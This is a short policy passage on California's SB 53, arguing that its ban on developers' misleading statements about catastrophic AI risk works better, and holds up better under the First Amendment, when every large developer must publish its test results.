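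SB 53 handles company statements better by forbidding developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The rule doesn't require anyone to express a belief, but a company whose internal tests alarm its staff risks breaking the law if it tells customers there is nothing to worry about. The rule is also easier to defend under the First Amendment, which does not protect misleading commercial speech. It works only if outsiders can find out what the tests showed, so the duty to publish results has to apply to every large developer, including those that see no danger.
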